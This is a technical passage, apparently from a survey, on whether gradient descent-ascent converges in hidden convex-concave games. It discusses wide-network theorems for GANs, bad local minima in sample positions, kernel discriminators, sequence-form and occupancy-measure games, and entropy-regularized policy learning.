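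As an illustration, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ran AltGDA on rock-paper-scissors. Each player controlled a five-dimensional input to a random network with GeLU units, and the network returned the probabilities of the three moves. The step size was 0.01, and each run had a limit of 100,000 steps. In the trajectory they show, both players end at the equilibrium, where each move has probability 1/3.

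The experiment adds limited support, partly because it does not compare different widths. Its loss also includes the kind of penalty that Sakos and colleagues used, here with ε = 1, which pushes each player's probabilities toward 1/3. In addition, its networks output probabilities, while the networks in the theorem have unrestricted outputs.

### How much of practice the theorem explains

The main theorem, about training weights, has no experiment at all. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe it as largely of theoretical interest, but they also present their framework as an explanation of why simple gradient methods often converge in practice. They list the following differences between their setting and common practice:

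| | In the theorem | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, fully connected | Usually deep, often with convolutional or residual layers |
| Training | AltGDA | Mostly double-loop methods, which approximate one player's best reply before each update of the other |
| Starting weights | Gaussian, with limits on the variances | Similar, such as the He, Xavier or LeCun schemes |

They consider the architecture the main gap and the choice of AltGDA the most harmless one. The starting weights don't match quite as closely as the table suggests. The LeCun scheme sets σ₁ = 1/√d and σ₂ = 1/√k, which satisfies the limit on σ₁σ₂. But the full formula for the width also contains 1/σ₁ to the fourth power or higher, which n³/d omits as a constant. With σ₁ = 1/√d and d = 1,000, this factor alone is at least a million, because the scheme suits inputs of length about √d and the theorem uses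 inputs of length 1.

The table also leaves out differences that matter as much. The proof uses exact gradients over the whole dataset, while practical training uses small random batches. It requires networks far wider, relative to the amount of data, than any in use. It also assumes a special form of loss that excludes some of the games the paper gives as examples.

GANs are the most important of these. The original GAN loss is linear in the generator's distribution, so its modulus μ for the generator is zero and the assumption of hidden strong convexity fails. The coupling does not fit either, because p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) is linear in p_G but not in D. The theorem also assumes that each network has its own fixed inputs, but a GAN discriminator takes in images from the generator, which change at every step.

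Adding a regularizer would supply the missing strong convexity but would generally move the solution. Suppose the data are flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Without a regularizer, the generator does best by producing heads with probability q = 0.7. Adding the penalty ½(q² + (1 − q)²) makes the loss strongly convex in the generator's distribution but moves the equilibrium to q ≈ 0.60. A smaller penalty moves the equilibrium less, but it lowers μ and therefore the guaranteed rate of convergence.

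Games with squared errors or similar terms for both players fit the theorem better. Even there, it guarantees only that the two networks reach an equilibrium of the game played on the n training examples. With 100 million weights per training output, many different networks produce the same equilibrium outputs on those examples but differ on other inputs. A convergence proof doesn't establish which of these networks training selects, or how well it would generalize to new data or a new opponent.

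Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite studies in which larger networks made adversarial training more robust, GAN training more stable and generated images more varied. These results fit the idea that width helps, but they don't show that σ_min is the reason. A larger network can also represent better strategies, which would improve the results even if training were no more likely to converge. A direct test would be to train the same game at several widths, track σ_min and the distance from the starting weights, and check whether convergence fails when σ_min approaches zero.

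## GAN training with wide networks: proofs, kernels and stuck samples

The width theorem of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis excludes GANs, partly because the GAN loss has no curvature in the generator's distribution. Four years earlier, Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, had proved a width theorem for a very simple kind of GAN. The generator has one hidden layer of k ReLU units,

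G(z) = V ReLU(Wz)

where z is a list of d normally distributed random numbers and each sample has m coordinates. Training changes W, while V keeps its random starting values. The discriminator is linear, D(x) = a · x, so its weights are just the m numbers in a. There are n data points and n noise vectors, and both sets stay fixed. If x̄ is the average data point and ḡ the average generated sample, the loss is

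L = a · (x̄ − ḡ) − ½‖a‖²

where the last term plays the role of the WGAN's Lipschitz constraint by discouraging large discriminator weights.

### Matching an average

The loss L depends on the generator only through ḡ, so we can treat ḡ as the generator's output. L is linear in ḡ and strongly concave in the discriminator's weights a. The discriminator's best reply is a = x̄ − ḡ, and substituting it gives ½‖x̄ − ḡ‖². The game therefore reduces to a least-squares regression with only m numbers to fit, however large the dataset is.

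The two-sided PL condition fails here, because against a fixed nonzero a the generator can keep lowering the loss without limit. Balaji and colleagues instead follow the error r = x̄ − ḡ and the weights a together. Along one singular direction of the generator's Jacobian, with singular value σ, simultaneous GDA with step sizes η_G and η_D gives approximately

r_new = r − η_G σ² a
a_new = a + η_D (r − a)

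With σ = 1, η_D = 0.1 and η_G = 0.01, both numbers eventually shrink by about 1.1% per step. The "−a" in the second line comes from the penalty. Without it, this would be the xy game and the pair would spiral outward. As in the small WGAN of Flokas and colleagues, curvature in the discriminator alone stops both players from circling, as long as σ is not zero.

The proof requires η_D to be at least 8σ_max² times η_G, which rules out oscillation. The two-line system can converge without meeting this condition. With both step sizes at 0.1 and σ = 1, it oscillates, but the oscillations shrink by about 4.6% per iteration. With the same step sizes and σ² = 20, it diverges.

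The two lines are exact only if J stays constant. The rest of the proof uses lazy training to show that in a wide network the true path stays close to the path with constant J. If the width satisfies

k ≥ C m d⁴ log(d)³

for some constant C, then with high probability the error after t steps is at most 5(1 − 10⁻⁵)ᵗ times its starting value, at the largest step sizes the theorem allows. That is a 2.7-fold reduction every 100,000 steps. The rate doesn't depend on the width because σ² grows like k while η_G must shrink like 1/k. A second theorem covers a discriminator that gives its best reply at every step. It needs the same width, and its guaranteed rate is slightly slower, with 4 × 10⁻⁶ in place of 10⁻⁵.

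For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, m is 3,072. With 100 random inputs, m d⁴ is about 3 × 10¹¹ hidden units, before the constant and the logarithm. A generator could match the same 3,072 averages by adding one constant vector to its samples. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also contains the term (n + 5)e^(−m/1500), which is about 6,500 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Because this exceeds 1, the theorem as stated guarantees nothing even for this small dataset, though its constants are probably very loose.

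A more basic limitation, which Balaji and colleagues acknowledge, is that a linear discriminator compares only averages. If the data are the two points −1 and 1 and the generator puts every sample at 0, then the averages match (ḡ = x̄), the best discriminator is a = 0, and training has solved this game perfectly.

Their general theorem also covers discriminators of the form a · ψ(x), where ψ is a fixed deep network with random weights, so the generator must match the average of every feature in ψ. The generator can also be deep. The theorem requires σ_min to be well above zero at the start of training and J to change little near that starting point. They leave open how wide a deep generator must be to meet these conditions.

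### Wider image GANs

Balaji and colleagues also trained practical GANs of different widths on CIFAR-10 and 64×64 celebrity faces. They used two standard convolutional designs, DCGAN and a residual network, and changed the width by varying the number of filters per layer in the generator and discriminator together. They scored the results by FID, a distance between the features of real and generated images, where lower is better.

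Scores improved with width and then levelled off at about 64 filters for DCGAN and 128 for the residual network, the widths people already used for these designs. Wider networks also reached good scores in fewer iterations and with less fluctuation. The gap between scores on training and held-out images did not grow, which is some evidence against memorization.

Widening the networks did not always improve scores, which got slightly worse when only one of the two networks grew beyond the standard width. In fully connected GANs for handwritten digits, scores also worsened a little when the number of hidden units rose from 1,024 to 2,048.

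These experiments support the claim that width helps, but they don't test the theorem's explanation. Both networks were deep, and the discriminator was far from linear and was trained for five steps for each generator step. The FID may also have fallen just because a wider generator can represent more. The useful widths are in the tens or hundreds, many orders of magnitude below 10¹¹. In a smaller experiment closer to the theorem, with a linear discriminator and normally distributed data, the error in the mean fell to zero once the generator was wide enough.

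More recent work suggests that wider networks do not always train more stably. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) found that GANs built from transformers became unstable as the networks grew, and dealt with this partly by adjusting the learning rate to the width. This is consistent with the theorem of Balaji and colleagues, which also requires a generator step size that shrinks as the width increases. Width raises σ_max along with σ_min, so a step size that works for a narrow network can be too large for a wide one.

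### Best replies and gradient steps

Limiting a linear discriminator to gradient steps makes very little difference, since the two theorems above are almost the same. The limit makes more of a difference if the discriminator's own weights can get stuck.

In *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2018), Li, Madry and colleagues studied a GAN with six parameters. The data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. The generator produces another such mixture, and its parameters are the two means. The discriminator outputs 1 on two intervals and 0 elsewhere, and its parameters are the four endpoints. With the best intervals, the loss is 1 plus the total variation distance between the two mixtures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

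Li and colleagues proved that if the discriminator switches to its best intervals at every step, gradient descent on the generator's two means brings it close to the data distribution, provided that those means start apart and the data's two means are also apart. The number of steps is polynomial in the inverse of the desired accuracy and in e^(C²), where C bounds the size of the means. For C = 5, e^(C²) is about 7 × 10¹⁰. They note that this dependence is unavoidable because the gradient becomes correspondingly small when the two mixtures are far apart.

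There is no such theorem for a discriminator that takes gradient steps, and simulations suggest why. The true means were −0.5 and 0.5, and each pair of starting means was tested with 120 random starting discriminators. When the discriminator played its best reply, training succeeded from every pair except those with equal means, but it often failed when both players took gradient steps. Letting the generator anticipate five discriminator steps helped, but many runs still failed.

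One cause is what Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse. Suppose the true means are −2 and 2, the generator's means are −1 and 2.5, and one of the discriminator's intervals runs from −1 to 0.2. The generator's density is higher than the data density throughout that interval, at 0.200 versus 0.123 at the left end and 0.111 versus 0.057 at the right end. The discriminator therefore gains by moving both ends inward. The interval shrinks to nothing and never reopens, so it no longer contributes to the generator's gradient.

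The loss is linear in the discriminator's output D(x), so the obvious remedy in output space is to raise D near −2, where the data are denser. But a small change of an endpoint changes D only at that endpoint, so the Jacobian's row is zero for almost every output. A wide network can change its output at many inputs at once, so width might well help here, though these simulations did not vary it.

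*SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gave a positive result for random samples and a nonlinear generator. The generator computes φ(Az), where φ is an activation function such as tanh and A is a matrix of weights. The data come from a generator of the same form with unknown weights A\*. A linear discriminator can recover the length of each row of A\*, which determines the distribution of each coordinate separately. (For activations like tanh, whose outputs average to zero, the discriminator first needs a ReLU.) Such a discriminator cannot recover how the coordinates depend on each other, so the main theorem uses a quadratic discriminator, D(x) = xᵀVx, with penalty ½‖V‖².

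Against the best V, the loss is half the squared difference between the second moments of the data and those of the samples. If the rows of A have length 1, the second moment of coordinates j and l is

Σ sᵢ² (aⱼ · aₗ)ⁱ

where aⱼ and aₗ are rows of A and the numbers sᵢ depend only on φ. For tanh only odd powers occur, so this sum increases with aⱼ · aₗ. Each term of the loss then has only one stationary point as a function of aⱼ · aₗ, at the correct value. Lei and colleagues use this to show that the loss has no bad local minima in A either, provided the generator has as many random inputs as outputs.

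No hidden layer has to be wide here. The main assumption is that the data come from exactly the right kind of generator. Without it, matching second moments may not be enough to match the distribution. For example, a fair coin with values −1 and 1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable.

The discriminator's part is also easier than it looks, because the penalty has curvature 1 and a gradient step of size 1 therefore lands exactly on the best reply. This makes the algorithm gradient descent on a single loss. The theorem requires about d⁵/ε² data points and batches of about d⁵/ε samples, where d is now the number of output coordinates and ε is the error. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about ten million data points and a million samples per step. In simulations with up to seven coordinates and between 500 and 10,000 data points, training recovered the generator every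 time.

The same paper contains a warning about hidden convexity. It considers games of the form

min over x, max over y, of Σ ReLU(Aᵢx + bᵢ) · y

which are linear in the ReLU outputs and linear in y. Lei and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such a game has a stationary point is NP-hard. A convex-concave loss in the outputs is therefore not enough to make a game tractable, and any positive theorem needs something more, such as width or a special kind of data.

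Best replies also explain what wide-network proofs achieve for training against input perturbations. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao and colleagues, 2019) shows that a wide enough network, trained on inputs perturbed by an attack algorithm, reaches a low loss against that attack. The proof uses a width exponential in the number of input coordinates. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the width to polynomial for ReLU networks. In both papers the attacker has no weights to train and chooses each perturbation after seeing the classifier. The theorems bound the classifier's robust loss, which is its loss under attack, but they don't show that the two sides approach a saddle point. There may not be one, as the earlier example with δ = ±1 showed.

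### Replacing the game with a convex problem

Another approach gives up on analysing GDA. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Convexity of Wasserstein GANs*, rewrite certain WGANs so that one player disappears. Their discriminator has one hidden layer,

D(x) = Σ vⱼ s(x · uⱼ)

with activation function s, inner weights uⱼ of length at most 1, and a penalty β|vⱼ| on each outer weight. Consider one hidden unit, and let its gap be its total activation on the data minus its total activation on the generated samples. The unit contributes vⱼ × gap − β|vⱼ| to the loss. If some uⱼ gives a gap larger than β in size, the discriminator can gain without limit by increasing |vⱼ|. If no uⱼ does, its best reply is to set every vⱼ to zero. The generator's problem is therefore to minimize its own penalty, subject to the condition that no possible hidden unit has a gap larger than β.

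The activation s determines what this condition requires. If s is linear, the sum of the samples must be close to the sum of the data, which is mean matching again. Sahiner and colleagues use this to argue that the theorem of Balaji and colleagues is unrealistic. If s(t) = t², the second moments must be close. If s is ReLU, the sums must be close on every part of the space where a hidden unit can be active, which is much more demanding.

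The quadratic case has an explicit solution if the generator's penalty is the sum of its squared outputs. If the data points are the rows of a matrix, the best generated samples form a matrix with the same singular directions, but each singular value c becomes √(c² − β), or zero if c² is below β. Weak directions in the data therefore disappear, and strong ones shrink slightly.

A second problem then finds weights that produce these samples. Sahiner and colleagues show that this problem is also equivalent to a convex one if the generator has one hidden layer of at least Nm + 1 ReLU units, where N is the number of noise vectors and m is the number of coordinates per sample. For 10,000 noise vectors and 3,072 coordinates, that is about 31 million units. Here, overparameterization makes all outputs reachable rather than keeping σ_min large along a training path.

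The convex problem can be solved in time polynomial in N if the noise matrix has a fixed rank r. But the problem has one block of variables for each pattern of active and inactive inputs that a ReLU unit can produce, and the bound on the number of patterns grows like r(N/r)ʳ. With N = 10,000 and r = 10, this expression equals 10³¹. For networks of ordinary size, the result is therefore more useful for understanding the problem's structure than for training.

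The explicit solution is practical, though. Sahiner and colleagues used linear generators to produce celebrity faces, starting at 4 by 4 pixels and doubling the resolution until 64 by 64. This took 153 seconds, compared with 11,696 seconds for GDA. The faces are recognizable but, as they say, no match for those of deep generators. The two times are also not strictly comparable, since the GDA version used a different penalty on the discriminator. The fast method was tested in a case where the discriminator uses only second moments.

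When the discriminator uses ReLU, the rewriting generally ends in another game. It is convex-concave, but each player's allowed choices depend on the other's, so the standard minimax theorem and the convergence results for GDA do not directly apply. For one-dimensional data it reduces to a convex problem after all. If the data are −1 and 1, and the two generated samples are w₁ and w₂, the problem is to minimize w₁² + w₂² subject to

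|w₁ + w₂| ≤ β, |w₁ + 1| ≤ β and |w₂ − 1| ≤ β

The solution is w₁ = −0.9 and w₂ = 0.9 when β = 0.1, and w₁ = w₂ = 0 when β = 1. Sahiner and colleagues present the second case as mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator covers only part of the data's variety. Two samples at 0 are the best solution when the discriminator is penalized this heavily, so a better optimizer would give the same result.

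### Two samples on one data point

The last problem is convex only because it pairs w₁ with −1 and w₂ with 1. The discriminator's output doesn't depend on how the samples are numbered, so w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = −0.9 would be just as good as w₁ = −0.9 and w₂ = 0.9. The average of these two solutions is w₁ = w₂ = 0, which the discriminator easily detects when β = 0.1, because a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x) has total activation 1 on the data and 0 on the samples. The set of good positions is therefore not convex.

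The problem disappears when we work with densities. Both arrangements have half their mass near −1 and half near 1, so they have the same density, and so does their average. The GAN loss can therefore be linear in the generator's density and still have bad local minima in the sample positions. We can improve a density by removing a little mass from one place and adding it at a distant one, but a sample has to move through the points in between, where the loss may rise.

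Take the original GAN loss with data at −1 and 1, and let the discriminator give its best reply from among all possible functions. The loss depends on the positions of the two samples as follows:

| Positions of the two samples | Loss |
|---|---|
| One at −1, the other at 1 | −1.39 |
| Both at −1 | −0.95 |
| One at −1, the other away from both data points | −0.69 |
| Both away from the data points | 0 |

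When both samples are at −1, the discriminator's best output there is 1/3, because the generator has twice as much mass at −1 as the data do. If one sample moves slightly, the discriminator can output 0 at its new position, since no data lie there, and the loss rises from −0.95 to −0.69. The loss drops to −1.39 only if the sample lands exactly on 1. Two samples on one data point are therefore a strict local minimum. If the generator could move mass instead, shifting 10% of it from −1 to 1 would lower the loss to −1.18, as in the coin example, without raising it first.

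Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, proved the general result that, with n data points and n samples, every arrangement that puts each sample on some data point is a strict local minimum. Only n! of these nⁿ arrangements cover all the data. For n = 10, that is about 3.6 million out of ten billion.

They also showed that a different loss, the relativistic pairing loss, removes these traps. It pairs each data point with a generated sample, and the discriminator's score depends on the difference between its outputs on the two. In the usual logistic version, the loss is the average of −log(1 + e^(D(y) − D(x))) over pairs of a data point x and a sample y. If both samples are at −1, the pair (−1, −1) contributes −log 2, because its two outputs must be equal. The discriminator can bring the contribution of the pair (1, −1) arbitrarily close to 0, so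 the loss is −0.35. As the sample paired with 1 moves away from −1, the loss stays at −0.35, a plateau instead of a barrier, until the sample reaches 1 and the loss falls to −0.69.

Plateaus are still a problem for gradient training because the gradient there doesn't move the sample. GDA can also circle even when the loss has no bad local minima. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined the relativistic pairing loss with penalties on the discriminator's slope at real and generated images. They proved that training then converges if it starts close to a solution, which most relativistic losses do not guarantee. With a modernized network design, their GAN beat the widely used StyleGAN2 on several image datasets without most of StyleGAN2's special tricks. This is good evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice, although the network design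 changed too. The local convergence result is much weaker than the global guarantees for wide networks.

### What a smooth discriminator changes

The table assumes a discriminator D that can jump from 1/3 to 0 over any distance, however short. Real discriminators are smoother, and generators depend on that smoothness because the gradient that moves a sample is the slope of D at its position. The loss determines an unrestricted discriminator's values only at the data points and the samples, so this slope isn't well defined. Franceschi and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to earlier theory in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*. To fix the problem, they modeled the discriminator as an infinitely wide network, whose training follows a fixed tangent kernel. Updating D at one input then also changes it at other inputs by an amount that the kernel determines, so D has a definite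 value and slope everywhere.

Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out the consequences near a solution. They replace the generator network with a list of sample positions, which GDA moves directly. The discriminator is a kernel function, and a typical choice of kernel is

K(x, x′) = e^(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²))

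where the bandwidth h is roughly the distance over which one point affects another. Each step adds a bump to D at every data point, subtracts one at every sample, and shrinks D slightly because of a penalty with strength λ. The samples then move uphill on D.

Suppose the data points are too far apart to affect each other. Near a data point with mass p, let there be N samples with mass q each, and let Δ = p − Nq be the missing mass. When all N samples are at the data point, D settles to (Δ/λ)K. If Δ is positive, D has a peak there, and a sample that moves away climbs back. If Δ is negative, D has a dip there, and samples at slightly different positions move apart.

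In the two-point example with both samples at −1, p and q are ½, so Δ = −½. This configuration was a strict local minimum for an unrestricted discriminator, but it is now an unstable equilibrium. That is an advantage of smooth discriminators, but a sample that leaves −1 must also reach 1. If one sample is held at −1, where it cancels the data point, and the discriminator gives its best reply with λ = 1, the other sample moves only because of the data point at 1. With bandwidth 1, the slope at −1 is about 0.14 and the sample moves to 1, but with bandwidth 0.3 the slope is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and, for practical purposes, the sample never leaves −1.

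If both samples are free and start at exactly the same position, they have the same slope and move together. With bandwidth 1, they end up at 0, where the slope is zero. The same symmetry traps the two equal means in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A generator network may avoid this because its samples come from different noise vectors, and its tangent kernel turns an equal push on two samples into unequal movements unless the two rows of the kernel have equal sums.

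For one sample near its own data point, Becker and colleagues give exact conditions for convergence. The table applies them to p = q = ½, λ = 1 and a discriminator step of 1:

| Bandwidth h | Converges smoothly | Converges with oscillation | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η_G below 1 | η_G from 1 to 4 | η_G above 4 |
| 0.1 | η_G below 0.01 | η_G from 0.01 to 0.04 | η_G above 0.04 |

The limits are proportional to h² because a narrower bump is steeper and more sharply curved. The penalty is essential because, near the solution, the sample's position and the slope of D interact like x and y in the xy game, and the pull toward the solution vanishes as λ goes to zero. A narrower kernel can speed up convergence near a data point, but only until λ sets the rate.

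These conditions apply only to samples that are already near the right data points, and they ignore the effect of the generator's weights because the samples are moved directly. They also show a trade-off that the width theorems don't cover. A narrow kernel lets the discriminator distinguish nearby points but gives distant samples no useful slope, while a broad kernel does the reverse. Widening the discriminator doesn't remove this trade-off, because the shape of the tangent kernel in the infinite-width limit depends on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights.

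## Games between policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Unlike a GAN generator, it computes these probabilities explicitly. If each player acts only once, the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities. With mixed strategies x and y and a payoff matrix A, the expected loss is xᵀAy.

A network usually outputs one score θ_a per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, x_a = e^(θ_a) / Σ e^(θ_b). Because the scores can be any real numbers, a bounded function of them is convex only if it is constant. This applies to both the loss and the entropy of a policy, which are bounded. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) proves that a matrix game with an entropy term, which makes it strongly convex-concave in the probabilities, can still be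 nonconvex-nonconcave in the scores. A matrix game between softmax policies is therefore a hidden convex-concave game.

### Two steps

When a player acts more than once, even the action probabilities are the wrong output. Suppose the first player can stop, with loss 0, or continue with probability p. If it continues, it goes left with probability q and otherwise right, while the second player guesses the direction. A correct guess costs the first player 1 and a wrong guess earns it 1. Against an opponent who always guesses left, the loss is

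p(2q − 1)

The loss is 0 at (p, q) = (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 0). At the midpoint (½, ½) it is 0, which is above the average of those two values, −½, so the loss is not convex in (p, q).

The remedy is to use the probability of each whole sequence of the player's own moves. Let u_L = pq be the probability of continuing and going left, and u_R = p(1 − q) the probability of continuing and going right. If the opponent guesses left with probability b, the loss is

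(u_L − u_R)(2b − 1)

which is linear in (u_L, u_R) and in b. The allowed pairs satisfy u_L ≥ 0, u_R ≥ 0 and u_L + u_R ≤ 1, and they form a convex set. The average of the two policies above is now u_L = 0 and u_R = ½, with a loss of −½. It corresponds to flipping a coin at the start and then following one of the two policies throughout.

Game theorists call this description the sequence form. It requires perfect recall, meaning a player never forgets what it has done or seen. The player can then turn any allowed point back into action probabilities by division, here q = u_L/(u_L + u_R). A player who forgot its first move would have to use the same q after different first moves, and its achievable sequence probabilities would generally not form a convex set.

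The division also shows why gradient training on p and q can fail when the player rarely continues. A change in q changes the sequence probabilities by only p times as much, so the Jacobian is nearly singular when p is close to 0. At p = 0 and q = 1, against the opponent who always guesses left, the first player's payoff has zero slope in q and negative slope in p, but p cannot go below 0. Neither player gains from a small move, although the first player could earn 1 by continuing and going right. Proofs about policy gradients therefore need to assume that every decision is reached often enough.

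### How often a policy visits each state

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. In many games, players do not need the full history, because the current state contains all the relevant information. In a Markov game, both players see the state, choose actions at the same time and receive a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions.

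The natural output here is the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there, with later steps counting less:

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γʰ × (probability of s and a at step h)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries of λ add up to 1. If the opponent's policy is fixed, one player's problem is a linear program, because the expected reward and all the constraints are linear in λ. The constraints require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that researchers used this hidden convexity to prove that policy gradients converge for a single learner before anyone applied it to games.

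With two players, however, the constraints on one player's occupancy measure depend on the other player's policy. Suppose γ = ½ and the first player starts in a room. At every step it tries the door, which the second player leaves unlocked with probability b, and once outside it stays there. It spends half its discounted time outside if b = 1, a third if b = ½ and none if b = 0, so an occupancy measure with half the time outside is possible only if b = 1. Occupancy measures therefore don't satisfy the minimax theorem's assumption that each player chooses from a fixed set, or the assumption in the definition of a hidden game that each player's output depends only on its own weights.

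The sets of policies do stay fixed, since each player can choose any action probabilities whatever the opponent does. The proofs below therefore use gradient steps on the policies. They use convexity in λ only to show that, against a fixed opponent, the gradient does not vanish before the player reaches an optimum.

### Independent policy gradients

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies players who learn without communicating. Each player sees the states, the rewards and its own actions, but not the opponent's actions. After each episode, it estimates its policy gradient with REINFORCE, a standard method that multiplies the total reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the player's actions. The player then uses this estimate to take a gradient step.

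They assume finitely many states and actions, and a probability of at least ζ > 0 that the game stops at each step. Policies are tables with one number per state and action, and players mix in some random actions to keep exploring. Under these assumptions, if the opponent's policy is fixed,

excess loss ≤ (C/ζ) × (largest first-order improvement) + exploration error

where the excess loss is what the player could save by a best reply. The constant C measures how much more often a best reply visits some state than the starting distribution does. If the game starts in a certain state with probability 1/1,000 and a best reply spends half its time there, C is at least 500.

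This condition is weaker than the PL condition, which bounds the squared gradient, because ordinary rewards are linear in λ and so not strongly convex. With all constants equal to 1, an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees a gradient of at least 0.014 under the PL condition but only 0.0001 under this one. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the two-sided PL theorem does not apply to their games.

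They prove convergence when the players learn at very different speeds. To reach accuracy ε, the minimizing player uses a step size proportional to ε^10.5 and the maximizing player uses one proportional to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the minimizing player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller. The maximizing player then stays close to a best reply, so the minimizing player in effect descends its own worst-case loss. That loss, averaged over the minimizing player's iterates, comes within ε of the value of the game after a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε, C, 1/ζ and the size of the game.

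The theorem's guarantee does not cover the fast player, and it could not, because a best reply can be a poor strategy. In matching pennies, every strategy is a best reply to an opponent who shows heads half the time, so the fast player may end up always showing heads. Finding a good strategy for both players requires a second training run with the speeds swapped. The players must also agree in advance on who is slow, so they are not fully independent.

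Whether the last iterate converges when both players learn at the same speed was left open, even for games with a single state. One of their examples, with particular numbers filled in, has the loss

V = (−xy + 0.1x − 0.1y) / (1 − 0.5x)

where x and y are the probabilities that the two players choose their first action. The denominator is there because the first player's choice affects how soon the game stops. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. At x = y = 0.9, GDA raises x at a rate of 2.8 and lowers y at a rate of only 1.8, so the distance to the equilibrium grows. The argument behind the preconditioned methods, in which this distance can only shrink, therefore fails even though the players control their action probabilities directly. In simulations, a method that takes gradients at a look-ahead point still converged on games of this kind.

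### A penalty on visits

Kalogiannis and colleagues recover a PL condition by adding the missing curvature. In their convex Markov games, a player's loss can be convex in its occupancy measure, not just linear. For example, it can include a penalty for visiting some states much more often than others. Nonlinear losses like this are not sums of rewards over time, so methods that learn a value for each state do not work, but policy gradients do.

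The regularizer subtracts (μ/2)‖λ₂‖² from the loss, where λ₂ is the second player's occupancy measure. This makes the loss μ-strongly concave in λ₂, although it stays nonconcave in the policy. Matching pennies shows what this achieves. Without the penalty, the second player's best reply jumps from always tails to always heads when the first player's probability of heads, a, passes ½. With the penalty, the second player shows heads with probability

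½ + (2a − 1)/μ

cut off at 0 and 1, so a small change in a causes only a limited change in the reply. They prove that best replies are unique and change smoothly in all regularized games of this type.

The proof assumes that policies are tables and that the game has a positive probability of starting in every state. The PL modulus is then μc², with

c = (1 − γ) × (smallest starting probability) / 2

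in the role that σ_min played earlier. For 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, c is 5 × 10⁻⁶. With μ = 0.01, the modulus is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

They analyse two algorithms. The nested one lets the second player take many gradient steps on the regularized loss before each step of the first player. The alternating one, a version of AltGDA, gives each player one step per round. In both, the first player ignores the regularizer, because its gradient depends on the second player's policy. This introduces an error proportional to μ, so μ must shrink in proportion to the desired accuracy ε. (The printed listing of the alternating method gives the regularizer to the first player instead, apparently by mistake.)

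The nested method finds an ε-approximate equilibrium within on the order of ε^(−11/2) iterations, and the alternating method within on the order of ε⁻⁶, each times a polynomial in the size of the game, 1/(1 − γ) and the inverse of the smallest starting probability. For ε = 0.01, the powers of ε alone are 10¹¹ and 10¹². The guarantee covers the best iterate, which the players would still have to identify. If the original game is strongly convex-concave in the occupancy measures, the number of iterations grows only as log(1/ε), and the last iterate of the alternating method converges in expectation.

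In the experiment, two players repeatedly played rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth move, and each remembered the previous round. Across 100 random starts, the amount an opponent could exploit fell to a small positive level and stayed there. A larger μ sped up convergence but raised the final level. Both players used a step size of 0.1, whereas the theorem requires a much smaller one for the first player, so the method worked here even though the theorem's conditions were not met.

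### What entropy adds and what it costs

A more common regularizer is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ x_a log x_a, which is largest for a uniform policy. Subtracting α times the first player's entropy from the loss and adding α times the second player's gives

xᵀAy + α Σ x_a log x_a − α Σ y_b log y_b

The second derivative of x log x is 1/x, which is at least 1 when x is a probability, so the game is strongly convex-concave in the probabilities with modulus α. At its unique saddle point, called a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(value/α), so better actions are more likely but none has probability zero.

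The size of the bias depends on α. Change matching pennies so that the second player wins 3, not 1, when both coins show heads. At the equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/3. With entropy, the saddle point becomes:

| α | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.323 | 0.346 | 0.05 |
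| 1 | 0.311 | 0.466 | 0.31 |

The gap is at most α(log n + log m) when the players have n and m actions. If a player at the regularized equilibrium could gain in the original game by switching strategies, the switch would lower that player's entropy term by at least as much, and this term can fall by at most α log n for one player and α log m for the other. With two actions each and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.14. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses this connection to find approximate Nash equilibria by solving the regularized game.

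KL regularization replaces the entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀, KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It adds the same curvature but biases the solution toward π₀ instead of the uniform policy.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turn this curvature into an algorithm, magnetic mirror descent. If q(a) is the current value of action a to a player, the new policy maximizes

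(average of q(a) under π) − α KL(π, π₀) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The second term pulls the policy toward the reference policy, the "magnet", and the third keeps it near the current policy π_t. The solution has a simple form in log-probabilities:

log π_new(a) = [log π_t(a) + αη log π₀(a) + ηq(a)] / (1 + αη) + constant

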